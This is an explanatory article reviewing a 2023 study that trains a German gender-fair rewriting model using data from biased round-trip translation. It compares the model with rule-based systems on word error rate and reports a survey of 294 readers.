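# The gender-fair rewriting model of Amrhein, Schottmann, Sennrich and Läubli

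## Gender-fair rewriting and the English test of reversed training data

Gender-fair rewriting is a computational linguistics task in which a program takes text that refers to people in the masculine by default and rewords it to include people of every gender. The program is usually a neural network like those used for translation, but its input and output are in the same language. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) built one for German and proposed an unusual source of training data, the bias of existing translation systems.

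The four authors are Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich of the University of Zurich, Florian Schottmann of the translation company Textshuttle, and Samuel Läubli of both. Amrhein did the work during an internship at Textshuttle. The team presented the work as a poster in Toronto on 12 July 2023, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference.

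Programs that generate text overproduce masculine forms and repeat stereotypes. Supertext, whose website describes Textshuttle's research, gives the example of translation software that turns the English "teacher" into the masculine "Lehrer" and "nurse" into the feminine "Krankenpflegerin", even where the other form would be right. Earlier programs for correcting such output relied on handwritten rules, which are manageable for English but much harder to write for German. Amrhein and colleagues wanted to avoid such rules. For English, they still used rules but applied them in reverse, to test whether this made the results worse. For German, they replaced the rules with a biased translation system and asked 294 readers to rate the result.

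### What counts as gender-fair in German

German marks gender on nouns, articles and adjectives, and the masculine is traditionally also used for mixed groups and people of unknown gender. "Studenten" can mean male students or students in general. Linguists call this second use the generic masculine. However, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) cites experiments in which people took such forms to mean mostly men. Writers who want to avoid the generic masculine can choose from several other forms.

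| Form | "Students" | Whom the form marks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | Studenten | men (everyone, by convention) |
| Pair form | Studentinnen und Studenten | women and men |
| Capital I | StudentInnen | women and men |
| Slash | Student/innen | women and men |
| Underscore ("gender gap") | Student_innen | women, men and non-binary people |
| Colon | Student:innen | women, men and non-binary people |
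| Gender star | Student\*innen | women, men and non-binary people |

Every alternative except the pair form takes the feminine "Studentinnen" and marks where the feminine ending begins. The German rewriter produces the star. No form has won general acceptance. On 14 July 2023, the Council for German Orthography (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) declined to recommend adding the star, underscore or colon to its official rules, which apply to schools and public administration. In its *Pressemitteilung vom 15.12.2023* (2023), the council reaffirmed that everyone should be addressed in a gender-fair way, but called this a task for society that spelling rules cannot solve.

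German writers can also avoid marking gender, for example with the plural "Studierende" ("those who are studying"). Amrhein and colleagues call such wording gender-neutral and reserve "gender-fair" for wording that marks all genders explicitly, but they don't apply the distinction very strictly. Their English models write singular "they", which is gender-neutral, though the team calls the output gender-fair for ease of reading. Their search for gender-fair German text also accepts the pair form, the capital I and the slash, which leave out non-binary people. *The Lou Dataset* (Waldis, Birrer and colleagues, 2024) counts neutral forms as gender-fair too. The distinction between neutral and fair wording matters in practice because an English rewriter mostly removes gender marking from a sentence, while the German one adds more.

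### Rewriters and their missing training pairs

Developers can also reduce gender bias in generated text by balancing a model's training data, altering the training algorithm, or changing how the finished model picks its words. These methods all change the model that produces the text. A rewriter edits the text afterwards, so it can be used on text written by a person or a machine.

Training a gender-fair rewriting model requires pairs of sentences, each with a source in biased wording and a target in gender-fair wording that the model learns to produce. Translation systems also learn from pairs, but those are plentiful because professional translators produce them. Hardly anyone writes a news article in the generic masculine and then rewrites it with gender stars. Amrhein and colleagues knew of one exception, a crowd-sourced English collection of 100,000 segments that Rebecca Qian and colleagues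 published in 2022.

The shortage shows in work on Arabic, which marks gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs. In *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) had a corpus of 80,326 annotated sentences for a related task, switching between masculine and feminine forms to suit the speaker and the listener. They judged the corpus too small for a single neural model and built a multi-step system combining rules and neural networks. Of the errors made by an earlier neural model of theirs, 68% were gendered words that it had failed to change.

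Researchers mostly score rewriters by word error rate (WER). One counts the words that would have to be substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I) to turn the output into a reference text, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

For example, the reference "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders" ("For every encounter with a student is different") has eight words. A program that leaves the generic masculine in place and writes "mit einem Schüler", with everything else correct, gets two words wrong. Its WER is 2/8, or 25%.

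A lower WER is better, but a program that changes nothing already gets most words right. On the English tests below, the unchanged input scores between roughly 9% and 14%, so a rewriter has to be judged against that baseline. WER also gives all words equal weight, and only one answer usually counts as correct. "Studierende" is an error wherever the reference has "Student\*innen", though many readers would be happy with either.

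### Forward Augmentation: rules that remove the bias

In 2021, two teams worked around the shortage for English. Each wrote rules that turned real sentences with gendered words into gender-neutral ones, then trained a neural network on the resulting pairs. Amrhein and colleagues call this approach, in which the source is real and the target is artificial, Forward Augmentation.

Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, began with 100 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 15 million that seemed to mention a single gendered person. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they", or "fireman" with "firefighter", takes only a lookup table. Verb agreement is harder, because "she knows" becomes "they know" but verbs with other subjects stay the same. In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow" while "is" stays, because its subject is "dream". To find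 the verbs that belong to "he" or "she", Sun and colleagues ran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

The other difficulty is that some words are ambiguous. "Her" becomes "their" in "this is her pen" but "them" in "this pen belongs to her". For such words, the team generated every variant of the sentence and chose the one to which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigned the highest probability.

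In *NeuTral Rewriter*, Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) handled the same two problems with different tools on about 2.26 million sentences from Reddit. They used a parser to choose between "their" and "them", replaced the pronouns, and then ran a grammar checker to fix phrases such as "they works". This method also sometimes produced errors, such as changing "He's worked" to "They are worked", because "'s" can stand for "is" or "has".

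Although the rules already work, a trained network needs less computation than a chain of parsers and may cope better with messy text. The two teams got different results on the second point. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the rules had a WER of 0.63% and the network trained on them 0.99%, with nearly half of the network's mistakes due to emojis, stray spaces and other rare symbols. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that the network did better, with a WER of 0.02% against 0.52% for the rules on Reddit sentences, and 0.18% against 0.45% on film subtitles.

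These results bear on one of Amrhein and colleagues' two objections to the method, that faulty rules put faulty sentences into the target and the network learns to imitate them. This can happen, but a few bad examples need not do much harm when most are right, and in English the networks often did not reproduce the errors. Given "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the rules of Sun and colleagues produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", but the network trained on the rules' output wrote "dance".

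Their other objection, that the rules do not carry over to languages like German, is harder to answer. In English, "The policemen search for a capable leader" needs one change, from "policemen" to "police officers". The German version, "Die Polizisten suchen einen fähigen Leiter", has to become "Die Polizist\*innen suchen eine\*n fähige\*n Leiter\*in". Four of its six words change, because the article and the adjective must agree with the noun in gender.

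Forward Augmentation in German would first need some way to predict which nouns refer to living beings. "Leiter", for example, can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the word for a leader should get a gender star. Nishtha Jain and colleagues had already tried the English approach on Spanish in 2021, and according to Amrhein and colleagues, the resulting model did not distinguish people from objects.

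### Backward Augmentation: rules that add the bias

The proposed remedy is what Amrhein and colleagues call Backward Augmentation. They search a large collection of text for sentences that are already gender-fair and use them as targets. They then apply rules to turn each target into a biased source sentence.

Forward and Backward Augmentation both train a network to rewrite biased sentences as gender-fair ones. Forward Augmentation maximises p(T_pseudo | S, θ), the probability of an artificial gender-fair sentence given a real biased one, where S is the source, T is the target and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. Backward Augmentation maximises p(T | S_pseudo, θ), the probability of a real gender-fair sentence given an artificial biased one.

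Reversing the training data puts the rule's mistakes in the input instead of the output. Suppose someone wrote "They know the answer" and a careless rule turns it into "She know the answer". The network is then trained on an ungrammatical input paired with a correct output. At worst, it learns to produce correct sentences from ungrammatical ones too. If the rule had worked forwards and produced "They knows the answer", the network would have learned to write that.

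Reversing the direction also removes some of the hard decisions. In the lookup tables, "her" maps to both "their" and "them", so a forward rule has to choose between them. In reverse, both map to "her" once the feminine is fixed, so no choice is needed. The German word "Leiter" can mean "leader" or "ladder", but this ambiguity doesn't arise in reverse because the gender-fair form "Leiter\*in" already refers to a person.

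The idea comes from machine translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to improve an English-to-German system and had far more plain German text than translated pairs. They used back-translation, which meant running the German through a German-to-English system, then using the machine's English as the source and the original German as the target. With 3.6 million such sentences, a single English-to-German system gained 2.8 to 2.9 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Sennrich also co-wrote the gender-fair rewriting paper, whose Backward Augmentation applies the same method within one language.

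The two translation studies that Amrhein and colleagues cite give mixed support for their claim that noise tends to be worse in the target than in the source. In one of them, *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) took a German-to-English system that scored 27.2 BLEU and added various kinds of bad data, up to the size of the clean data. French sentences lowered the score by 2.2 points in the target and 0.4 in the source. Scrambled word order did more harm in the source, where it lowered the score by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 in the target.

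Untranslated text did by far the most damage. When the target was a copy of the German source, the score fell to 3.2 because the system learned to copy. Copied text on the source side lowered the score by 0.3. Rewriting rules produce the same kind of pair when they fail to change a sentence. Under Forward Augmentation, a gendered sentence that the rules miss becomes its own target, which teaches the network to leave gendered words unchanged. Under Backward Augmentation, a missed sentence is gender-fair on both sides, which is harmless; Amrhein and colleagues add such pairs on purpose. The comparison with translation is imperfect, since a rewriter should copy most words, but it is probably a better argument for the reversal than the general claim about noise.

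Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) compared the two directions in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*. Using a poor system to produce the data did more harm in the forward direction. In their Finnish-to-English experiment, improving the forward system by 6 BLEU points raised the final score by 2 points, while improving the backward system by 9 points raised it by only 1.1. For French to English, forward-made data often gave higher BLEU scores when the test input was originally written in French. Human raters nonetheless found the back-translation system more fluent on such input, rating it 4.05 against 3.60 on a five-point scale.

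That last finding matters for the English rewriting test, where most of the input is natural text and the gender-neutral reference was created later. If anything, automatic scores on such a test should favour Forward Augmentation.

### The English experiment

Amrhein and colleagues tested the reversal on English because good forward rules already existed. They merged the lookup tables of the two 2021 teams, rewrote the teams' rules in a single program, and reversed both tables and rules to make a backward version. The data for both versions came from OSCAR, a large collection of web text. The team selected segments with at least one biased word from the tables for the forward data, and segments with at least one gender-fair word for the backward data. After filtering out duplicates and junk, they kept a random 5 million segments for each version.

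Each target then appeared with three sources: one with only masculine forms, one with only feminine forms, and one already gender-fair. This made about 15 million pairs per direction. Segments that needed no rewriting were added to these pairs, making up 30% of the total, so that the network would also learn when to leave a text unchanged.

Many of the English segments selected as "real gender-fair text" were presumably about groups of people and not examples of inclusive wording, because the tables include "they", which is also the ordinary plural. The rules would have changed "they" to "he" or "she" in those segments too. This may not matter much for training, because the strange sentences end up on the source side. German star forms do not have this problem because writers use them deliberately.

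Both cases used the same small Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), with six layers to process the source and six to generate the target. Its dimensions follow those of the 2021 systems, but the software and vocabulary differ.

The team tested on five sets from the earlier work. Sun and colleagues supplied 500 gendered and 500 non-gendered sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news, film quotes and jokes. Vanmassenhove and colleagues supplied 500 film subtitles, 500 Reddit sentences and WinoBias+, which has 3,167 constructed sentences. The figures are WER in percent.

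| System | Mixed, non-gendered | Mixed, gendered | Subtitles | Reddit | WinoBias+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.00 | 10.72 | 14.03 | 10.85 | 8.70 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | – | – | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Forward Augmentation, reimplemented | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Backward Augmentation | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

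The last two rows are the ones to compare, since they share rules, network and amount of data. Backward Augmentation is ahead by 0.06 points on subtitles and Reddit and by 0.01 on WinoBias+, and behind by 0.01 on the gendered mixed set. These differences are tiny: if a subtitle has ten words, 500 subtitles have 5,000 words, and 0.06 points is three of them. Amrhein and colleagues checked significance by redrawing the test sentences at random 1,000 times, and they rightly say that the backward model "matches" the forward one.

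The two rows from 2021 need more caution because those systems were trained on other data and the test sets have since changed slightly. Amrhein and colleagues corrected mistakes in the reference texts and removed grammar repairs unrelated to gender. They also changed "themselves" to "themself" in the older system's output to match their own references. These changes are sensible, and they say the changes put the system of Vanmassenhove and colleagues at a slight disadvantage because it also repairs grammar. But on Reddit, that system's WER rose from the published 0.02% to 0.75% in the new table, while the WER for Sun and colleagues' system fell from 0.99% to 0.57%. A claim that Backward Augmentation beats the earlier systems would depend partly on these adjustments, but the claim of parity does not, because the reimplemented forward model was scored against the same references.

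So reversing the direction in English loses no accuracy but gains very little. Both directions still depended on handwritten rules, and the backward rules were easy to get only because someone had already written the forward ones. German has no such forward rules to start from, and removing a gender-fair ending does not always leave the masculine form. Lobin (2023), writing about the spelling council's July meeting, gives the example of "Kolleg\*innen" (colleagues), which becomes "Kolleg" without the star and ending, not the masculine plural "Kollegen". Rules would have to supply the right masculine plural for every such noun, and the right articles and adjectives for the singulars. Amrhein and colleagues doubted that rules in either direction would ever cover the language completely, and for German they used a translation system to turn gender-fair text into biased text.

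## German training data made with a biased translation system

Amrhein and colleagues call their German method Round-trip Augmentation. Like Backward Augmentation, it uses real gender-fair text as the target, but the biased source comes from a translation system instead of rules. The system translates each German sentence into English and then back into German. English works well as the pivot language because most of its nouns for people carry no gender. "Student\*innen" becomes "students", so the system has to supply a gender when it translates back into German, and it nearly always supplies the masculine.

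### From web text to sentence pairs

The team first searched the German part of OSCAR, the web collection from the English experiment, for gender-fair wording. They used one short search pattern for each alternative to the generic masculine, from the pair form to the star. The pattern for the star matches any run of letters followed by "\*innen", so it needs no parser or list of nouns for people. In the targets, the team converted the other forms to the star so that the rewriter would learn to produce only that form.

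Two existing models that Facebook had built for a 2019 translation competition then translated the sentences into English and back. The team checked 100 random sentences by hand and found that about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as generic masculines. With a sample of that size, the estimate could be off by several percentage points, but the method doesn't need an exact rate because pairs that stay gender-fair on both sides are harmless.

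After the round trip, the team removed duplicates and noisy segments, such as those longer than 150 words or those in which fewer than half the characters were letters, leaving 8.8 million pairs. As in English, the team added gender-fair copies as extra sources, along with non-gendered text. The copies kept the original writer's spelling, so a source with "Student:innen" could have a target with "Student\*innen". The network was the same small Transformer as before.

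### Merging the translation into the original

Round-trip translation changes more than gender. The earlier example sentence about encounters with students, "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders", continues "auch die Familien sind verschieden" ("the families are different too"). It came back as "weil jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler anders ist, sind auch die Familien anders". The team wanted the masculine "einem Schüler", but the translation also replaced "Denn" and "verschieden", moved a verb, and changed the meaning slightly, so that the families now differ because the encounters do. A network trained on this pair would learn to paraphrase as well as to add gender stars.

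The team therefore wrote a merging step that keeps the original sentence and swaps in only the gendered words. For each gender-fair word in the original, a program looks for the most similar word in the round-trip translation. It uses a standard similarity score from the Python programming language:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both words

"Schüler\*in" has ten characters and "Schüler" has seven. All seven match, which makes 14 matching characters out of 17 across the two words, a score of 0.82. The pair "einem\*r" and "einem" scores 10/12, or 0.83. Both scores exceed the cutoff of 0.6, so the program puts "einem Schüler" into the original sentence and changes nothing else. The source is now "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler ist anders, auch die Familien sind verschieden".

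If any gender-fair word in a sentence has no match, the program keeps the whole round-trip translation as the source. This probably happens often with nouns whose vowel changes. "Ärzt\*in" (doctor) and the masculine "Arzt" share only three characters in sequence and score 0.55. Merging can also insert a word in the wrong grammatical case, because the word comes from a sentence with a different structure. The team accepted such errors because they appear only in the source.

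### Adding singular nouns and feminine sources

The web text contained far more gender-fair plurals than singulars. Singulars are also harder to rewrite, because the article and adjectives have to change along with the noun. To get more singulars, the team prompted GerPT2, a German version of GPT-2, with openings such as "Ein\*e Leiter\*in" ("a leader"). One continuation reads like a job advertisement for "eine\*n freundliche\*n, zuverlässige\*n und flexible\*n Mitarbeiter\*in" ("a friendly, reliable and flexible employee").

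The team split this output into sentences and kept those with singular forms. Sentences that began with one of the prompts also had to contain another gender-fair form, so that the training data would not have too many sentences with the same opening. This produced about 3.4 million more targets, which the team then put through the round trip to get their biased sources.

The other gap was in the sources, where the translation system produced so few feminine nouns that the network had little chance to learn how to handle them. The team therefore fine-tuned (further trained) the English-to-German model so that a tag on the English sentence would steer the gender of the German one, a method they call gender control.

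The examples came from pair forms in existing translation data. "Schülerinnen und Schüler aus vielen Nationen lernen hier gemeinsam" ("Students from many nations learn together here") yields two examples, one with a feminine tag on the English and only "Schülerinnen" in the German, and one with a masculine tag and only "Schüler". Deleting half of the pair is safe in the plural because German plural articles and adjectives are the same for every gender. In the singular it could break agreement, so the team made only one example from each singular pair, using the gender of whichever form came first.

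Even with the feminine tag, 36% of the forms in a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences were masculine, compared with 90% from the original model and 94% with the masculine tag. The team still obtained about 8.7 million feminine sources for the web text and 2 million for the GerPT2 text.

### The newspaper test

For the test, the team drew sentences from TIGER, a collection of German newspaper articles from the 1990s. They chose 300 sentences without gendered forms and 1,200 with them, balanced between masculine and feminine and between singular and plural.

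Amrhein et al. compared the rewriter with a rule-based program that Diesner-Mayer and Seidel describe in *Supporting Gender-neutral Writing in German* (2022). That program analyses sentence grammar, works out which words refer to the same person, recognises names and looks up word forms in a database. In its developers' test on 238 TIGER articles, it found about 88% of the generic masculines and offered a grammatical correction for about 94% of those.

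The figures below are WER in percent, and the last four columns break down the result for gendered sentences.

| System | Non-gendered | Gendered | Masculine | Feminine | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.00 | 20.56 | 19.07 | 22.05 | 15.98 | 24.06 |
| Diesner-Mayer and Seidel (rules) | 0.17 | 15.01 | 7.81 | 22.22 | 10.39 | 18.55 |
| Round trip only | 0.13 | 17.95 | 16.13 | 19.76 | 11.04 | 23.22 |
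| With merging | 0.29 | 16.36 | 13.72 | 18.99 | 8.29 | 22.52 |
| With merging and GerPT2 text | 0.27 | 15.37 | 13.24 | 17.51 | 8.05 | 20.97 |
| With merging and gender control | 0.17 | 14.02 | 14.04 | 14.00 | 4.12 | 21.58 |
| With all additions | 0.17 | 13.18 | 13.33 | 13.03 | 4.67 | 19.69 |

Every addition improved the score, and the full version beat the rules by 1.83 points. With the biased translation model in its original state, the plain round trip scored 17.95%, and adding merging and GerPT2 text lowered this only to 15.37%, still slightly worse than the rules. Only the two versions with gender control beat the rules, and they used a translation model that the team had trained to be less one-sided.

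The full version also leaves many errors. It reduced the WER of the unchanged text by only about 36%, whereas the English rewriters reduced it by more than 95% on every gendered test. Most of the remaining errors are in the singular, where the WER fell only from 24.06% to 19.69%. In the plural, where often only the noun has to change, it fell from 15.98% to 4.67%.

### Where the rules do better

On masculine forms, which gender-fair rewriting is mainly meant to replace, the rules had a WER of 7.81% and the full rewriter 13.33%. The rules did worse overall because of feminine forms, where their WER was 22.22%, slightly higher than if the text had been left alone. Diesner-Mayer and Seidel built their program to correct the generic masculine, and Amrhein and colleagues say its rules probably don't cover feminine forms at all.

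The rewriter's later gains also came mostly from the feminine half of the test. Between the merged version and the full one, the WER fell from 18.99% to 13.03% on feminine forms, but only from 13.72% to 13.33% on masculine forms.

The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of forms in the test. If m is the share of masculine cases, and masculine and feminine sentences are equally long, the two systems would score:

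rewriter = 13.33m + 13.03(1 − m)

rules = 7.81m + 22.22(1 − m)

The two are equal when m is about 0.62, so the rules would do better on any text in which more than about 62% of the cases are masculine. It is reasonable to assume equal length here because the overall scores in the table are almost exactly the averages of the masculine and feminine scores.

The share of masculine nouns in ordinary news is well past that point. For *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024), two annotators marked every reference to a person in 261 German press texts. Of the nouns for people, 24.97% were generic masculines, 22.93% were masculines for specific men, and 8.04% were feminine forms. About 86% of the nouns in these three groups were therefore masculine. At that share, the formulas give a WER of about 9.9% for the rules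 and 13.3% for the rewriter.

This estimate is rough because it treats a share of nouns as a share of test cases. The test sentences also have unusually many gendered words, and about a fifth of their words have to change. In the press texts, the figure is 0.95% of all words, but Müller-Spitzer and colleagues did not count references to specific people as needing a change. In a whole article, both systems would have a much lower WER, and needless changes to other sentences would matter more. The two systems tied at 0.17% on the 300 non-gendered sentences.

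Amrhein and colleagues point out that the rule-based program corrects "Strassenbauarbeiter" (road construction worker) but misses "Arbeitergesetz" (employee legislation), where the gendered noun comes first. They add that it misses any noun not in its database and that parser mistakes can spoil the result. These are real weaknesses, but someone could add rules for feminine forms, and the masculine score shows that the existing rules work well on what they cover. The rewriter's clearer advantage is that nobody had to write German grammar rules for it.

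### Whether an earlier neural rewriter existed

Amrhein and colleagues compared their model only with rules because they knew of no neural rewriter for German. The most likely candidate for an earlier one is Inclusify, a writing aid that came out of a 2021 project with a German federal research institute. *INCLUSIFY* (Pomerenke, 2022) describes a program that looks up phrases in a database and adjusts the grammar around their replacements. It uses neural networks to analyse the sentence but not to write the new one, so it was not an earlier version of the team's model. The user gets a list of suggestions, and in 44% of test cases one of the first five matched the wording of the original gender-inclusive text.

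Pomerenke also tried prompting OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, a neural network, to rewrite sentences. It was worse than Inclusify at finding the words to change, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed words and false alarms) of 0.605 against 0.852. It often produced a feminine form instead of an inclusive one, and Pomerenke judged it unreliable for the task. The claim to be first therefore holds for a neural network trained, rather than prompted, to rewrite German in this way.

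The idea of reversing the training data has a German precedent. Pomerenke's report proposes, but does not build, a model that would learn from real inclusive text and artificial exclusive versions of it, made with a database or rules. It suggests leaving grammatical errors in those versions uncorrected, in the hope that they would do little harm. This approach is Backward Augmentation, but the report does not propose using a translation system's bias instead of rules.

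### Rewriting words for known people

The test's reference text puts a star in singular forms whether they refer to real people or unspecified ones, which is open to objection. If an article calls a named woman "die Ministerin" ("the minister"), the feminine is accurate, and changing it to "der\*die Minister\*in" removes information about her gender.

By contrast, Müller-Spitzer and colleagues leave "Parteichef" (party leader) unchanged where it refers to the politician Kurt Beck. Pomerenke likewise considers some masculines justified because they refer only to men, and counts Inclusify's inability to recognise them as a limitation. This is hard to fix because whether a masculine refers only to men often depends on context. In a text about citizens voting, for instance, one has to know whether women could vote.

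Amrhein and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. First, it is consistent with the English work, which changes every "he" and "she" to "they", whoever the person is. Second, the gender in the input may be wrong. If a translation system has translated from a language with genderless pronouns, its "he" may be a guess, and a rewriter that keeps it would repeat any mistake. They consider it less biased to mention all genders than to assume that every gender in the input is right.

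The second reason is a good one for machine translations but weaker for newspaper articles, which make up the test, because their writers usually know whom they are writing about. The two annotators of the press texts never agreed that a feminine form was used generically, so feminine nouns in German news almost always refer to actual women. Many editors would not want these forms rewritten, but the rewriter's lead over the rules comes from them.

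### When a biased model can help correct its bias

From these results, Amrhein and colleagues argue more generally that people who know about a model's bias can use that model to help correct it. A system that consistently turns "Student\*innen" into "Studenten" translates badly, but its output can serve as the input half of the training pairs, which then doesn't have to be written by hand. The rewriter doesn't pick up the bias because it is trained to produce only the other half. Other researchers had already used round-trip translation to make training data for tasks such as grammar correction, making use of the translation system's mistakes. Amrhein and colleagues say they are the first to use its social biases.

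The argument depends on conditions that German happens to meet. Someone has to know about the bias beforehand to search for text without it and choose a pivot language that exposes it. The bias also has to be predictable. If the translation system had kept the gender-fair form half the time, half of the pairs would have trained the network only to copy. A bias in one direction produces training data for that direction only, which is why feminine forms improved little until the team added gender control.

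The last condition is that a search can find enough good text and that this text serves as the target. The gender star makes such text easy to find in German. Gender-neutral wording has no such mark, and Hauser (2023), in *Adapting Gender-Inclusive Rewriting Models to Gender-Neutral German*, found that about 58% of the segments matched by a list of neutral terms were not about people. Amrhein and colleagues suggest also using their approach to remove opinionated wording, but neutral prose has no such mark either. They say that nobody knows how much gender-fair text a language needs before the method works.

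Their best model only partly meets this last condition. GerPT2 generated about 3.4 million of its 12.2 million gender-fair targets, more than a quarter, so the training data may again include the faulty targets that Backward Augmentation was meant to keep out. Adding the GerPT2 text to the version with gender control lowered the WER on singular forms from 21.58% to 19.69% but raised it on plurals from 4.12% to 4.67%.

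## How 294 readers rated the rewritten texts

The best version of the German rewriter still got about 13% of the words wrong on the newspaper test. Word error rate doesn't measure how much these errors matter to readers, so Amrhein and colleagues surveyed readers on whether they saw the flawed output as more gender-fair than the original, and whether they would accept errors to avoid biased wording.

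### Who took part and what they read

The team looked for people whom biased wording might offend, since they would benefit most from a rewriter. Eleven networks working on gender and discrimination shared the invitation in newsletters and on social media. Eight were Swiss, including Zurich Pride and Transgender Network Switzerland, and the rest were Austrian or German. Of the 294 volunteers, 141 were female, 82 non-binary, 55 male and 16 other.

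Each volunteer read six paragraphs, each from a different German text: admission rules for forester training, an insurer's privacy policy, instructions for the card game UNO, a news article about the non-binary actor Ezra Miller, a company blog about customer loyalty, and the package insert of a contraceptive pill. Every paragraph had three versions: the original, the rewriter's output, and a version one of the authors rewrote by hand.

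The team divided these versions among three questionnaires and randomly assigned each volunteer to one. Volunteers saw all three kinds of version but no paragraph twice, so nobody could compare a rewritten paragraph with its original. About 98 people read each version of a paragraph. Each volunteer rated the statement "This text is gender-fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for six paragraphs, which gave 1,764 responses in total. The team did not tell volunteers which version they were reading, though a text without any stars is easy to recognise.

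### The ratings

On average, the originals scored 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and the human versions 3.98. One way to read these numbers is to ask how much of the distance between the original and the human version the rewriter covered:

gap closed = (rewriter − original) / (human − original)

Overall, this is (2.93 − 1.79) / (3.98 − 1.79), or about 52%. The table applies the formula to each paragraph. Its last column, based on the printed texts, shows how many expressions the human version changes and how many of those the rewriter changes in the same way. An article and its noun count as one expression.

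| Paragraph | Original | Rewriter | Human | Gap closed | Matching changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forester training | 2.25 | 2.97 | 4.21 | 37% | 3 of 7 |
| Privacy policy | 1.82 | 3.27 | 3.91 | 69% | 2 of 4 |
| Game instructions | 1.27 | 1.86 | 4.03 | 21% | 0 of 8 |
| News article | 1.67 | 2.21 | 3.67 | 27% | 1 of 6 |
| Company blog | 1.57 | 3.56 | 4.05 | 80% | 3 of 7 |
| Package insert | 2.18 | 3.71 | 4.01 | 84% | 2 of 4 |
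| All | 1.79 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 52% | 11 of 36 |

Readers rated the rewriter's version better than the original for every paragraph. Amrhein and colleagues give no significance tests for these means, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences. If ratings typically vary by about 1.2 points between readers, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 98 is about 0.17. The smallest difference in the table, 0.54 for the news article, is about three times that. The figure of 52% is less certain because it averages only six paragraphs, with results ranging from 21% to 84%, and another six could easily give a different figure.

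The rewriter also closed half the gap while making less than a third of the changes. Readers may take even a few gender stars as a sign that the writer means to include everyone. Which changes are missing also seems to matter.

### What the rewriter got wrong

The game instructions did worst. They are about a single unnamed player, so nearly every gendered expression is a pronoun or a singular noun with an article. The human version changes "er" ("he") to "er\*sie" and "der nächste Spieler" ("the next player") to "der\*die nächste Spieler\*in". The rewriter left all the pronouns masculine and changed only two nouns, both incorrectly. It wrote "der nächste Spieler\*in", with only a masculine article, and "der nächste Spieler\*innen", which combines a singular article with a plural noun.

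In the six paragraphs, the rewriter changed "er" only one of the six times it appeared. The training data may explain this, because the team searched the web for nouns ending in "innen" and so collected gender-fair pronouns only when they were in the same sentence. The merging step may have made this worse. Its similarity formula gives "er\*sie" and "er" a score of 4/8, or 0.5, which is below the cutoff of 0.6. Many sentences with this pronoun therefore probably kept the whole round-trip translation as their source, including its unrelated changes.

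The pronouns matter more in the news article because they refer to Miller, a real person who is not a man. The rewriter changed one "er" for Miller to "er\*sie" but left two others unchanged, along with the masculine "der" in the clause that describes Miller as non-binary. It also changed "Besucherin", which refers to a 23-year-old woman, to "Besucher\*in". The rewritten article therefore hides the woman's gender, which the original gives, and still presents Miller mostly as a man. The human version also has "Besucher\*in", following the team's decision to rewrite words for known people.

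Readers seem to have minded missed compounds much less. In the company blog, the rewriter correctly changed "Käufer" (buyers), "Unternehmer" (business owner) and "ihm" (him). It missed only four compounds that begin with "Kunden" (customers), such as "Kundenkarte" (loyalty card), and still closed 80% of the gap. Like the rule-based program, the rewriter has trouble with compounds that begin with a gendered noun. It changed only one of the six in these paragraphs, "Kundendaten" (customer data) in the privacy policy.

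The package insert had the best result, although the rewriter twice left "Ihren Arzt" ("your doctor") in the generic masculine. It changed two feminine nouns for people who take the pill, "Anwenderinnen" and "Langzeitanwenderinnen" (users and long-term users). Some trans men and non-binary people take the pill too, and more than a quarter of the volunteers were non-binary. Rewriting feminine nouns therefore makes more sense here than in the newspaper test.

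### Whether readers prefer errors over bias

After the ratings, the volunteers said how far they agreed that, if the gender-fair wording of a text has errors, they "prefer an error-free non-gender-fair version". Of the 294 volunteers, 201 (68%) disagreed, 51 (17%) agreed, and 42 were neutral or did not answer. Of the 201 who disagreed, 198 had rated the rewriter's paragraphs higher on average than the originals. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that "users prefer errors over bias".

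The ratings add little support to this conclusion, because readers could rate a text as fairer and still not want it. Of the 51 people who would rather have the error-free text, 35 had also rated the rewriter's paragraphs as more gender-fair. The conclusion therefore depends on the answers to one question. Disagreeing with the statement in that question doesn't necessarily mean preferring the faulty text, since people with no preference would disagree too.

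The question also didn't specify the kind of errors. Someone may forgive a misplaced star but not "der nächste Spieler\*innen". The volunteers had at least just read some of the rewriter's output, though they didn't know which paragraphs it had produced. A more direct test would have shown them a paragraph's original and rewritten versions side by side and asked which they would rather read or publish.

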